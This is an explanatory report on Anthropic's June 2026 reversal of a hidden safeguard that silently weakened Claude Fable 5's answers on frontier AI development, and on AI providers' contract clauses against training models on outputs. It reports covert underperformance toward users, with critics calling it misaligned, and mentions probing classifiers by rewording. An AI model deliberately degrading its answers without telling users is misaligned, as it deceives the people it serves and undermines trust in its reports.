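# Anthropic's June 2026 reversal and AI providers' rules on training models from their outputs

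## What Anthropic reversed in June 2026 and what it kept

Companies that sell access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, set rules for using them. Most of the rules deal with harm to other people, such as fraud or weapons. A few protect the provider by barring customers from using the model to build a rival or from training other models on its outputs, though the wording varies by provider. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, provoked wide protest with a technical measure that enforced its ban on building rivals. It changed the measure within two days but kept the ban.

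In these rules, an output is anything a model returns to a user, including text, code, labels for a dataset and scores for someone else's answers. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can gain some of the teacher's ability even if the student's developer never sees the teacher's parameters, the numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. People often loosely call these models "open-source", although their training data and code may remain private.

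Three kinds of document bind users. Consumer terms are the contract for individuals who use a chatbot or pay for a personal subscription. Commercial terms are the contract for businesses and developers, including those who reach the model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. A usage policy lists prohibited uses and applies alongside either contract. Two kinds of clause in these documents affect people who build models. A competing-use clause forbids using the service to build a rival product or model. An output-training clause forbids training models on the service's outputs, and may cover all models or only competing ones.

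The June dispute began with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. A system card places no obligations on customers.

### The hidden safeguard

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same parameters, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has different safeguards and runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that flag requests on sensitive topics. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the public since April, partly because it judged them too good at getting past computer defences.

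In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three areas that the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request in any of them would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user would get a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open-weight models, quoted this statement in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects.

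A fourth area appeared in the system card, on page 13 of 319. Anthropic wrote there that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", and gave three examples:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software that runs a new model's first and largest round of training;
- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many chips;
- the design of machine-learning accelerators, the chips themselves.

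Fable 5 would not pass these requests to another model or notify the user. Willison (2026), a software developer, reprinted the passage on his blog and bolded the statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

Anthropic listed three methods for weakening the answers, which would still come from Fable 5. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received different text from what the user sent. It could apply steering vectors, adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a small amount of extra training that changes behaviour without retraining the whole model.

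Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders had no way to check this estimate because the design meant that a user who received a poor answer about a training pipeline could not tell an intervention from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic gave two reasons for this frontier-development safeguard. The first was concern about speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable protections, though the company said it remained uncertain how severe these risks were. The second, which Anthropic gave from the first day, was that the safeguard would help enforce an existing clause. Using Claude to develop competing models "already violates our Terms of Service", the company said, and a technical barrier would stop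 the people most willing to ignore the terms.

In the same card, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers in AI research. That finding is slightly awkward for the risk argument but compatible with it. Anthropic's formal threshold concerns models that could replace senior researchers or dramatically speed up their work, and a model can help a rival's engineers long before it reaches that point. Still, Anthropic was applying a much lower threshold to outsiders' use of the model than to the model's overall danger.

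### What the critics objected to

The protest mixed two complaints, one about secrecy and one about the withholding itself, and the reversal dealt with only the first.

Lambert objected mostly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted him calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". In his newsletter, Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned AI", meaning that it works against the person it is supposed to serve. He accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, writing that they might frustrate people but that Anthropic was within its rights to impose them and consistent in doing so. He asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, which is close to what it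 adopted a day later. He also thought the measure looked far more like an attempt to protect a market position than a safety precaution, partly because it worked differently from every other safeguard in the release.

Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety talk had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His worry about the credibility of AI safety holds whatever Anthropic's actual motive was, because it concerns how others would read the company's conduct.

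Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that if the restriction is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, the lab with the top-ranked model should be the one that agrees not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access. Anthropic instead kept using its best model for its own research and promised to hinder others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and everyone else would fall further behind. Howard was arguing from Anthropic's premise, and he added in the thread that Willison reprinted that he did not want to slow the process himself and would rather open it up.

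Part of this argument is weak. Howard held that the frontier would stand still "by definition" under his rule, but a rival with the top model's help could overtake that model and so move the frontier. His point about asymmetry is much harder to answer. Anthropic describes in the system card how it uses Mythos 5 extensively in its own daily work, including research and engineering. Its stated worry was about developers who lack adequate safeguards, but the classifiers it describes respond to the topic of a request, so a careful laboratory and a reckless one would get the same treatment if they asked for the same thing.

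Some critics feared that the policy would affect many people outside rival laboratories. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked bitterly that Fable would turn "a bit dumb" on the AI part of work on Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that others thought the policy would keep academics from benchmarking the model or doing AI research in the public interest. Medical applications of machine learning are not much like the three examples in the card, and Anthropic had said that the vast majority of coding work would be unaffected. But because the safeguard was hidden, users had to guess what it covered, and a researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI engineering might unknowingly have published scores for a weakened model.

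### The apology and the new behaviour

Anthropic reversed its decision on Wednesday 10 June, late in the evening according to Understanding AI. The company told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible and that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and it apologised. Willison (2026) relayed the statement on 11 June.

Anthropic gave its fullest defence of the original choice alongside its apology, in a post from its ClaudeDevs account on X. It argued that someone trying to get around a visible safeguard can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so the safeguard has to withstand systematic probing, and building one that can takes time. An invisible safeguard doesn't show users when it has fired, so Anthropic said it could aim one at a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake), and release the model sooner.

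This makes sense as engineering, but honest customers need the same signal that attackers use for probing. They need it to know what they have bought and to complain when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic had also accepted the burden of making safeguards visible in the other three areas at the same launch, so the difficulty was time. The company conceded this when it wrote that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

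The change also had a drawback for users. A spokesperson told Goldman that they might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Fable 5's filters were already flagging harmless questions. On that same Wednesday, Understanding AI's reporter typed "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, although the question drew a normal answer by the time the article appeared. The biology filter was presumably responsible, but the example gives an idea of how a broad, visible classifier behaves in its first week.

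What happens to a flagged request now depends on how the user reaches the model. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request falls back automatically to the most recent Opus model, which in June was Opus 4.8, and the user learns which model answered. On the API, Anthropic by default blocks the request and returns a structured category giving the reason. A developer who wants an answer from a weaker model has to code the fallback themselves or opt in to one on Anthropic's servers. Most press reports used the word "downgrade", which fits the apps better than the API.

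### Two versions of Section 1.5

Anthropic reissued the system card on 11 June with a changelog, so readers can compare the old and new wording of Section 1.5, which started the controversy.

| | Original, 9 June | Revised, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of frontier LLM development | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same three |
| Effect of a flag | A weakened answer from Fable 5 | Fallback to an Opus model in the apps; a refusal by default on the API |
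| Notice to the user | None | The name of the answering model, or a refusal category |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No estimate |
| Assurance about other work | No effect on the vast majority of coding | Should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research |
| Competing models | Already a violation of the terms | Already a violation of the terms |

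Most of the differences follow from the new mechanism, including the missing estimate, since the 0.03% described a narrow, invisible filter and Anthropic was now building a broader one. Anthropic says in the revised text that it put "robustness and coverage" first to launch sooner and that better precision would come later. The assurance to users now extends to AI research, which is what the critics cared about, but its wording has changed from "will not" to "should not".

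Anthropic also dropped a phrase justifying the measure by recent models' ability to speed up their own development. It kept the rest of the risk argument and, almost word for word, the sentence about the terms of service, replacing "safeguards" with "classifiers". In the revised card, the phrase "Terms of Service" links to the consumer terms, although the commercial terms would apply to anyone building a model through the API.

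The changelog lists four edits to the card connected with the safeguard. Anthropic rewrote Section 1.5, deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the hidden version, and adjusted a section on the model's welfare. It also removed the word "further" from a passage on risk, to make clear that this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. In that passage, Anthropic still says that its terms do not permit other frontier developers to use its tools for significant AI research and development, and that the safeguard reduces their incentive to try.

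In the welfare section, Anthropic describes the hidden version of the measure as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase these signs of distress. In the section's heading, Anthropic calls the measure "competitive use safeguards", which is much closer to the contractual ground than to the risk argument. The heading is thin evidence of motive, but it suggests that people inside the company saw the measure at least partly as a guard against competitors.

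By the time of the revision, Anthropic was also publicly citing national security as a reason for the safeguards. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding it, for example by optimising chips that adversaries have developed. Neither version of Section 1.5 mentions national security. In the same exchange, Anthropic confirmed that it would keep downgrading some requests, partly because its terms prohibit using its models to create competing AI systems. It described that prohibition as standard across the industry.

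Anthropic made the safeguard visible but kept both the restriction it enforces and the contract clause behind that restriction. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better if Anthropic dropped this category of refusals entirely.

### How the story turned into a ban on open-source work

Short retellings omit most of these distinctions. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, and Goldman both described Anthropic as retreating from a "policy", which is a fair word for what the company had announced. But to someone who has not seen the system card, a policy that an AI company applies to its customers sounds like a clause in the terms of service. Longer reports also contained errors. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 had silently defaulted to a less capable model, but Anthropic had stated in the original card that it would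 not switch models.

The open-source element came from the critics. Lambert, who builds open models, accused Anthropic of antagonism first towards open-weight models and then towards open AI research in general, and ended his essay with a call to rally behind an American open-source ecosystem. Howard wanted frontier research opened to everyone. In a short social media post, "Anthropic retreats from its policy" and "open-source developers are furious" can easily become the claim that Anthropic's terms had banned open-source work and that Anthropic then removed the ban.

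Nothing in the June documents supports that claim. The classifiers respond to the kind of help a person asks for, and Section 1.5 does not make the finished model's licence relevant. A company that keeps its parameters secret and a volunteer group that publishes them would trigger the same classifier by asking the same question about a pretraining pipeline. Anthropic's clauses concern competition and contain no separate ban on open-source work. In June, open-weight developers gained notice when a request is refused, but the company did not mention any change to its terms in the apology or the changelog.

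The frontier-development safeguard concerns help with engineering. A developer can ask Claude to debug a training cluster without training a model on Claude's answers, so the episode was not directly about distillation. Anthropic had a separate classifier for distillation attempts, which it announced at launch and did not withdraw.

### The safeguard since June

The evidence that the measure survived is in a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. In describing a test of how fallback affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic says there that blocked cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, while blocked requests in biology and in AI research and development went to Opus 5, a newer model. The section on novel safeguards is gone, and the summary mentions extra protections in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity", so someone who followed only the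 later system cards could conclude that Anthropic had quietly dropped the measure.

Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also names only cybersecurity and biology under safeguards. But the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, still lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that may fall back, now to Opus 5. Its examples still include distributed training and accelerator design, but they no longer include pretraining pipelines. They now include writing kernels (low-level programs that run directly on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips", which fits the national-security reason that the spokesperson gave in June. Requests about pretraining pipelines may still fall back, because Anthropic offers the list only as a set of examples.

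According to the same page, the app now labels each response with the model that wrote it. If a user switches off automatic fallback, a blocked request pauses the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger them.

Anthropic describes the safeguard most explicitly to developers, in *Refusals and fallback*, part of its API documentation. It gives the safeguard its own refusal category, "frontier_llm", and warns that benign machine-learning work can also trigger it. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has produced no output. It says that charging discourages people from testing the safeguards at scale, and that the categories it charges for are those where it measures few false positives as of September 2026. If that is right, Anthropic has largely delivered the precision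 it promised in June, although it still charges researchers when the safeguard refuses a harmless request.

In the system card, Anthropic had put the risk of faster AI development first and the breach of contract second. Its definition of the API category "frontier_llm" mentions only the contract. The category covers requests that could help with the development of competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

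## What Anthropic's terms forbid

Anthropic's ban on building rivals, which it enforced in June, is one of several restrictions it places on people who develop AI. Its consumer terms and commercial terms each have a competing-use clause, but the wording differs. Its usage policy has an output-training clause, which covers far more models than either competing-use clause.

According to Anthropic's index of legal documents, the consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, falls under whichever contract governs the account, so a researcher who uses it at home and at work may have agreed to two different clauses.

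| | Consumer terms | Commercial terms | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 8 October 2025 | 17 June 2025 | 12 November 2026 |
| Forbidden conduct | Developing competing products or services, including developing or training "any" AI model | Accessing the service to build a competing product or service, including training competing models | Using outputs to train an AI model |
| Models covered | Unclear | Competing models | All models |
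| Exception in the clause | None | Express approval | Prior authorization |

### "Any" in the consumer terms

Under section 3 of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individuals may not use Claude to develop products or services that compete with Anthropic's, "including to develop or train any" AI or machine-learning algorithms or models. They also may not resell the service or help anyone else do any of this. Anthropic's UK consumer terms use the same wording.

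The word "any" makes the clause ambiguous. If "including" introduces examples of competing products, the clause covers only models that compete, and a botanist may train a leaf classifier with Claude's help. If "including" extends the ban, the clause forbids training any model, and the botanist is in breach.

The mention of resale gives the broad reading some support. Reselling access to Claude doesn't involve developing anything, so the list seems to contain more than examples of product development. But under the broad reading, a student who asked Claude for help with a statistics assignment would break the clause, because it restricts every use of the service and fitting a regression line to a spreadsheet is a simple form of machine learning. Anthropic can hardly mean to forbid that, so the narrow reading is more plausible, though Anthropic could have made it certain by adding one word,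 as it did in the commercial terms.

Section 3 also restricts how people collect data. Users may not scrape or harvest data from the service except as the terms permit, and they may not access it with a script or bot without an API key unless Anthropic explicitly allows it. Someone who automates the chat app to gather thousands of answers has probably broken the terms, even if they never train a model on those answers.

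### "Competing" in the commercial terms

Under section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses agree not to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including by training "competing AI models" or reselling the service, except where Anthropic has expressly approved. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or support a third party's attempt at any of this. ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, gives the effective date as 17 June 2025 and had recorded no later version as of its last capture on 21 October 2026.

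A business therefore doesn't breach D.4 by training a model that doesn't compete with Anthropic's. But Anthropic does not define "competing", as ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products* also points out. Claude can translate, summarise, classify and write code, so almost any language model does something Claude also does. On a strict view, even a company's in-house translation model competes, because the company would otherwise pay for Claude. On a looser view, a model competes only if its developer offers it to the same customers for the same range of work.

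Section M.6 of the same contract makes the uncertainty a little worse for customers. Under that section, "including" is not limiting, so the ban can cover more than its two examples. The section also treats neither party as the drafter, which weakens the familiar argument that doubts about a contract should be resolved against whoever wrote it.

The exception is also ambiguous, because the words "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" now follow the mention of resale and could apply to resale alone. In the versions of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) that took effect in January and on 1 May, the clause did not mention resale, and the exception came directly after "competing AI models". Anthropic later inserted resale between the two phrases, probably without intending to rule out approval for model training.

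D.4 also depends on why a customer accesses the service. Suppose a company uses Claude for a year to answer support questions and then decides to train a rival chatbot on the transcripts. It can argue that it never accessed Claude to build a competitor. That argument would fail under the usage policy, which restricts what people do with outputs.

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, the contract for American primary and secondary schools and their teachers, repeated D.4, the clause that applies to businesses, word for word in July 2026. Few schools are likely to build a rival to Claude, so Anthropic seems to have carried over standard text without much thought about education.

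### Every model in the usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "use outputs to train an AI model" without "prior authorization from Anthropic", and gives "model scraping" and "model distillation" as examples. The restriction is one of the Universal Usage Standards, which apply to all users and uses. ConductAtlas listed the new version on 9 October 2026, and its *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives the effective date as 12 November.

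The word "competing" does not appear in this restriction, so a hospital needs permission to train a classifier for patient letters, just as a rival does to train a chatbot. Both contracts make the usage policy part of the agreement. A business whose model competes with nobody can therefore comply with D.4 and still break its contract by training that model on Claude's answers without permission. D.4 grants no right to train the models it doesn't forbid.

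People easily read the missing word "competing" back into the policy. ConductAtlas's archive is more reliable for dates than for paraphrases. Its analysis, which a language model generated and no person read, describes a ban on training "competing AI models", although the summary on the same page correctly refers to "other AI models".

The policy is narrower than the contracts in one respect, because it covers only the use of outputs for training, not all help with building a model. Code is an output too, so a developer who runs a training script written by Claude is literally using an output to train a model. But Anthropic's examples suggest that the policy is about outputs used as training data. Anthropic also said in June that its frontier-development safeguard should not affect most AI development, and it would be odd to say so if every training script from Claude needed permission.

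Anthropic also defines users as people who submit inputs to its products, so someone who only downloads a dataset that another person made with Claude is not a user. AI developers as a group can still be customers, because Anthropic says the policy does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

### How the wording has changed since 2023

The output-training clause began as a ban that did not mention permission. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September that year, prohibited people from using Anthropic's products to "utilize prompts and results to train an AI model". Anthropic called this "model scraping" and listed it with spam and malware as abusive or fraudulent content.

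Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June, prohibited "unauthorized utilization of prompts and completions" for the same purpose. "Completions" is an older name for outputs. The company had moved this prohibition to a list of platform abuses, such as opening multiple accounts to avoid detection.

The current version differs from the 2024 text in three ways. It no longer mentions prompts, so people can train on their own inputs without breaking this clause. It now names distillation. It also replaces "unauthorized" with a requirement for Anthropic's prior authorization. Under the 2024 wording, a business could have argued that its contract forbade only competing models and so implicitly authorized the rest. That argument is harder to make when Anthropic has to give permission beforehand.

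These changes may predate November 2026. In its account of that month's revision, ConductAtlas mentions new provisions on weapons, a verification programme for security researchers and revised enforcement language, but no change to the training clause.

The competing-use clauses come from Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), which took effect on 6 September of that year and applied to both individuals and businesses, including those using the API. These terms barred them from developing products that "supplant or compete with" Anthropic's services, and gave developing or training "any" model as an example. When Anthropic wrote separate commercial terms in January 2024, it limited the example to competing models and added the exception for express approval. The terms for individuals kept "any". By October 2025, Anthropic had removed "supplant" from the individual terms and added resale to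 the prohibited uses.

This history can support either reading of the consumer clause. Anthropic knew how to write a narrower clause, yet it kept the broad wording for individuals even when it revised the sentence around it. But the phrase may be left over from a contract Anthropic wrote before it had thought much about customers training small models. The second explanation seems more likely, because an individual's leaf classifier threatens the company no more than a business's would.

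The archived texts also show that Anthropic kept its commercial clause when it made the safeguard visible in June. ConductAtlas captured D.4 on 11 May 2026, about a month before Fable 5 appeared, and the clause was identical in November. The consumer terms were still dated October 2025 in June, and the change ConductAtlas lists for that month was to Anthropic's privacy policy.

### How Anthropic explains the rules

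Anthropic gives its own interpretation in a help article, Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* It begins strictly, stating that customers may not use its services to train or develop AI models "without our written permission". Further down, it tells them that they can use outputs to train models that don't compete with its own. Its examples of permitted tools are:

- sentiment analysis;
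- content categorisation;
- summarisation;
- information extraction;
- semantic search, which finds text by meaning;
- anomaly detection.

Anthropic lists general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation as prohibited. This list is the closest Anthropic comes to defining "competing", and it favours the looser view, that a model competes only if it resembles Claude in its general range. Summarisation tools are still hard to classify, because many of them are small language models that could write other kinds of text if asked.

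The prohibited list also includes "using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce. Someone who has Claude label reviews as positive or negative and trains a classifier on those labels is using Claude's outputs as targets, yet sentiment analysis is first on the permitted list. The two lists are consistent only if the prohibition on training targets covers only competing models. Anthropic probably means this, since it introduces the prohibited list with a sentence about competitive models.

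The article predates the November usage policy, and the two do not match. A customer could treat the article as standing written permission for models that don't compete, which would satisfy the policy's requirement for authorization. That reading is sensible, and it would be strange for Anthropic to punish someone for following its published advice. But the commercial terms list the documents that make up the agreement, such as the usage policy and the pricing page, and help articles are not among them. Anthropic can rewrite an article at any time, while it normally has to give business customers 30 days' notice before changing the contract.

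### Why the clauses affect open-weight researchers

Like the June classifiers, these clauses apply to both open-weight and closed models. Whether someone breaches the contracts depends on whether their product competes, and whether they breach the usage policy depends on whether they trained on outputs. A company that trains a chatbot on Claude's answers breaches both the usage policy and the competing-use clause in its contract, even if it keeps the parameters secret. A group can build an open-weight model without breaching either if it uses only its own data and does not use Claude.

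Even so, the clauses seriously constrain people who build open models. Many of them work on general-purpose language models, which can chat and write open-ended text and so match the help article's description of a competing model. Giving the model away may not help, because a free model can draw customers from a paid one, perhaps more effectively than another paid model would, and Anthropic makes no exception for non-commercial projects. A researcher who trains a much more specialised model avoids the competition problem but still needs permission under the usage policy, unless the help article counts as permission.

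A laboratory that publishes Claude's answers so that others can train chatbots on them might also breach D.4, which bars business customers from supporting a third party's attempt to build a competitor. Open projects tend to document where their training data came from, so they may publish evidence of a breach that a more secretive company could conceal.

### Owning outputs without being free to train on them

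Owning outputs does not let customers do whatever they like with them, though customers often assume it does. Anthropic agrees in section B of its commercial terms that the customer "owns its Outputs". In the consumer terms, it assigns to the user all its "right, title, and interest—if any—in Outputs". "If any" means that Anthropic hands over whatever rights it has without claiming to have any.

A customer can own Claude's answers and still be bound by the ban, because the customer agreed to it. Anthropic doesn't need to own the answers to hold the customer to that agreement, just as someone who sells a house can hold the buyer to a promise not to open a shop in it.

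Anthropic also makes the assignment "subject to" compliance with the terms, so a person who trains a model in breach may never receive Anthropic's rights in the outputs. Business customers are better protected than individuals because Anthropic agrees, without that condition, that they own their outputs before making the conditional assignment. Individuals have only the conditional assignment. Anthropic does not specify in either contract whether a later breach undoes the transfer of outputs that a customer generated while complying.

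In 2023, Anthropic authorised users to use outputs for permitted purposes but did not assign them any rights. Business customers gained ownership of outputs with the separate commercial terms of January 2024.

The contracts also differ on whether Anthropic may train models on customers' inputs and outputs. It may not train on those of business customers. It may train on those of individuals unless they opt out, and even then it may use conversations that they rate or that its safety systems flag. Individuals who haven't opted out let Anthropic train on their whole conversations, but they need Anthropic's permission to train a model on Claude's responses.

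### Asking for permission

Anthropic refers to "express" approval in its commercial terms, "prior" authorization in its usage policy and "written" permission in its help article. It doesn't specify a form, a contact, the criteria for a decision or a timeframe in any of these documents. In 2023 it invited people to email its user-safety address if they were unsure whether the policy allowed their project. In the current policy, it gives the same address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs.

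The usage policy mentions verification programmes that give approved applicants adjusted safeguards on cybersecurity and the life sciences, but Anthropic does not describe either programme as a way to get permission for model training. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor use restrictions for some government customers, but offers no equivalent for universities.

None of the clauses exempts academic researchers, and Anthropic's legal index lists no research licence. A university group that wants to distil Claude into a small model to study how distillation works needs the same permission as a commercial rival. Anthropic may grant such requests privately. The commercial terms allow changes that both parties sign, so a large customer with lawyers and an account manager can at least try to negotiate, while a doctoral student on a Pro plan would first have to find out whom to ask.

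## What OpenAI's and Google's terms forbid

OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's two largest rivals, also restrict customers who develop AI. Their main clauses cover rival models, while Anthropic's commercial terms also cover rival products. OpenAI's rule is nearly the same for individuals and businesses. Google's rule depends on how a person accesses its Gemini models and is strictest for ordinary users of the Gemini app.

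| Contract | Effective date | What the ban restricts | Models covered | Training expressly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | 1 January 2026 | Use of outputs | Models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | 1 January 2026 | Use of outputs | Models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | In-house classifiers and similar models; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
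| Google, Gemini app | 30 July 2026 | Use of outputs | All models | None |
| Google, Gemini API | 23 March 2026 | Use of the service | Models that compete with the API or Google AI Studio | Tuning of Google's own models |

### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, forbid using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". This output-training clause covers only competing models, so people who train other models don't need permission. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* and its terms for schoolteachers contain the same ban.

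OpenAI doesn't define "compete". Its consumer terms refer to models that compete with the company, while its business contract refers to models that compete with the company's products and services. The difference may be small, but it is easier to compare a model with a list of products than with a company that may have unannounced plans.

"Develop" is broader than "train". If ChatGPT writes the code for a rival's training run, the rival has used an output to develop a competing model, even if none of ChatGPT's answers enter the training data. Anthropic's usage policy, which restricts using outputs "to train", probably doesn't cover this.

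OpenAI defines "Output", with a capital letter, as what a user receives in response to that user's own input. It uses lowercase "output" for the answers other people get. On a strict reading, the clause therefore covers a person's own conversations with ChatGPT but not a file of someone else's conversations found online. OpenAI may not have intended this.

Users own their outputs, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't make the transfer of its rights conditional on compliance with the terms. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, however, OpenAI keeps its rights in ChatGPT's spoken answers, allows only non-commercial use of them and forbids users to distribute them as audio files. These limits apply to anyone who collects this speech to train a voice model, even if the model competes with nobody. The service terms contain no general rule on training models from outputs.

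### The Permitted Exception for businesses

Businesses and developers agree to the OpenAI Services Agreement. Section 3.3(e) bars them from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". They also may not permit their end users to do this. End users include anyone who uses a product built on OpenAI's API by the customer, so a company whose support chatbot runs on an OpenAI model has to consider how its own customers use the answers.

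In the version of the agreement from May 2025, OpenAI defines the Permitted Exception as using outputs for two kinds of work:

- developing models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided that the customer doesn't distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties;
- fine-tuning or customising models that OpenAI itself provides, through its fine-tuning service or other services on its pricing page.

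OpenAI gives classifiers and embeddings as examples of the first kind. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that software can group texts with similar meanings.

The exception matters only for models that the ban would otherwise cover, so it is not a complete list of the training OpenAI allows. A company whose model doesn't compete with OpenAI needs no exception, and this contract does not stop it from selling or publishing the model. The condition about distribution applies to models that do compete, such as an embedding model that does the same job as one OpenAI sells.

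Publishing such a model's parameters distributes it even if nobody pays, so the exception does not cover an open-weight release of a competing classifier. It also does not cover selling access to the classifier through an API.

It is less clear whether some arrangements qualify. A developer might put the classifier on a free website, where the public can send it text but can't download it. Or a company might run the classifier inside a product it sells, so that buyers see the sorted results but never receive the model. The second arrangement probably qualifies, because OpenAI restricts the supply of the model and doesn't mention its results, but a cautious lawyer would want written confirmation.

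The words "primarily intended" make the developer's purpose matter. A general chatbot doesn't qualify just because it can also sort emails.

The second permitted use is distillation into another OpenAI model. A customer can collect answers from a large OpenAI model and use them to fine-tune a smaller one, which OpenAI still hosts and charges for.

OpenAI reissued the agreement effective 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). The US General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, approved a government version on 30 April 2026. Section 3.3(e) of that version has the same wording, including the reference to the Permitted Exception, so OpenAI almost certainly kept the clause in the January agreement.

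### OpenAI's separate bans on extraction

Two other restrictions can catch people who collect training data, whether or not their model competes with OpenAI.

The first concerns automation. Individuals may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A script that sends ChatGPT ten thousand questions and saves the answers breaks this rule whatever the answers are for. Business customers pay for an API built for automated requests, so their contract forbids only extracting data in ways the services don't permit. It separately prohibits bypassing rate limits and other usage limits.

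The second is a ban on reverse engineering. In the business contract, OpenAI defines this to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", in which someone sends a model many carefully chosen queries and uses the answers to reconstruct it or build a close copy. Distillation works in a similar way, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to distinguish the two.

The Permitted Exception applies only to section 3.3(e), while section 3.3(d) bans reverse engineering and extraction attacks. If ordinary distillation counted as extraction, a customer could breach 3.3(d) by training a classifier that 3.3(e) allows. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended that, so extraction presumably means trying to copy OpenAI's model or discover how it works internally. The consumer terms also ban reverse engineering but don't mention extraction attacks.

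### OpenAI's wording since March 2023

In its terms of 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) already barred people from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". It also banned automated extraction except through the API. The ban on competing models did not capitalise "output", so the argument that other people's conversations fall outside it was weaker then. By 11 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) had adopted the capitalised wording that it still uses for individuals.

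OpenAI had a separate contract for businesses by August 2023, when it issued its *Business terms* (2023). In the version of 14 November that year, OpenAI (2023) followed the ban with the same two allowances for training that appear in the later Services Agreement, but did not name them. The Services Agreement replaced the business terms on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum. OpenAI then moved the allowances to a definition, called them the Permitted Exception, and tied the fine-tuning part to services listed on its pricing page.

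More recently, OpenAI extended the ban to data that ChatGPT sends to outside apps, such as a restaurant's booking site. Its App Developer Terms of 17 December 2025 forbid the makers of these apps to use "App Requests to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A developer can therefore receive restricted data from ChatGPT without asking it a question.

### Google's rule for the Gemini app

Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms* puts the Gemini app under the company's general Terms of Service, along with Search, Maps and Gmail. In the version that took effect on 30 July 2026, Google (2026) gives examples of prohibited abuse, including using "AI-generated content from our services" to develop machine-learning models or related technology.

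Google's ban covers every model, whether or not it competes with Google's own. Anthropic's usage policy also covers every model, but Anthropic mentions that users can get authorization, and Google doesn't. The introduction to Google's list forbids abuse, harm and disruption, and Google lists model development as an example of abuse. A user who argued that training a small classifier does none of these things would therefore have a weak case.

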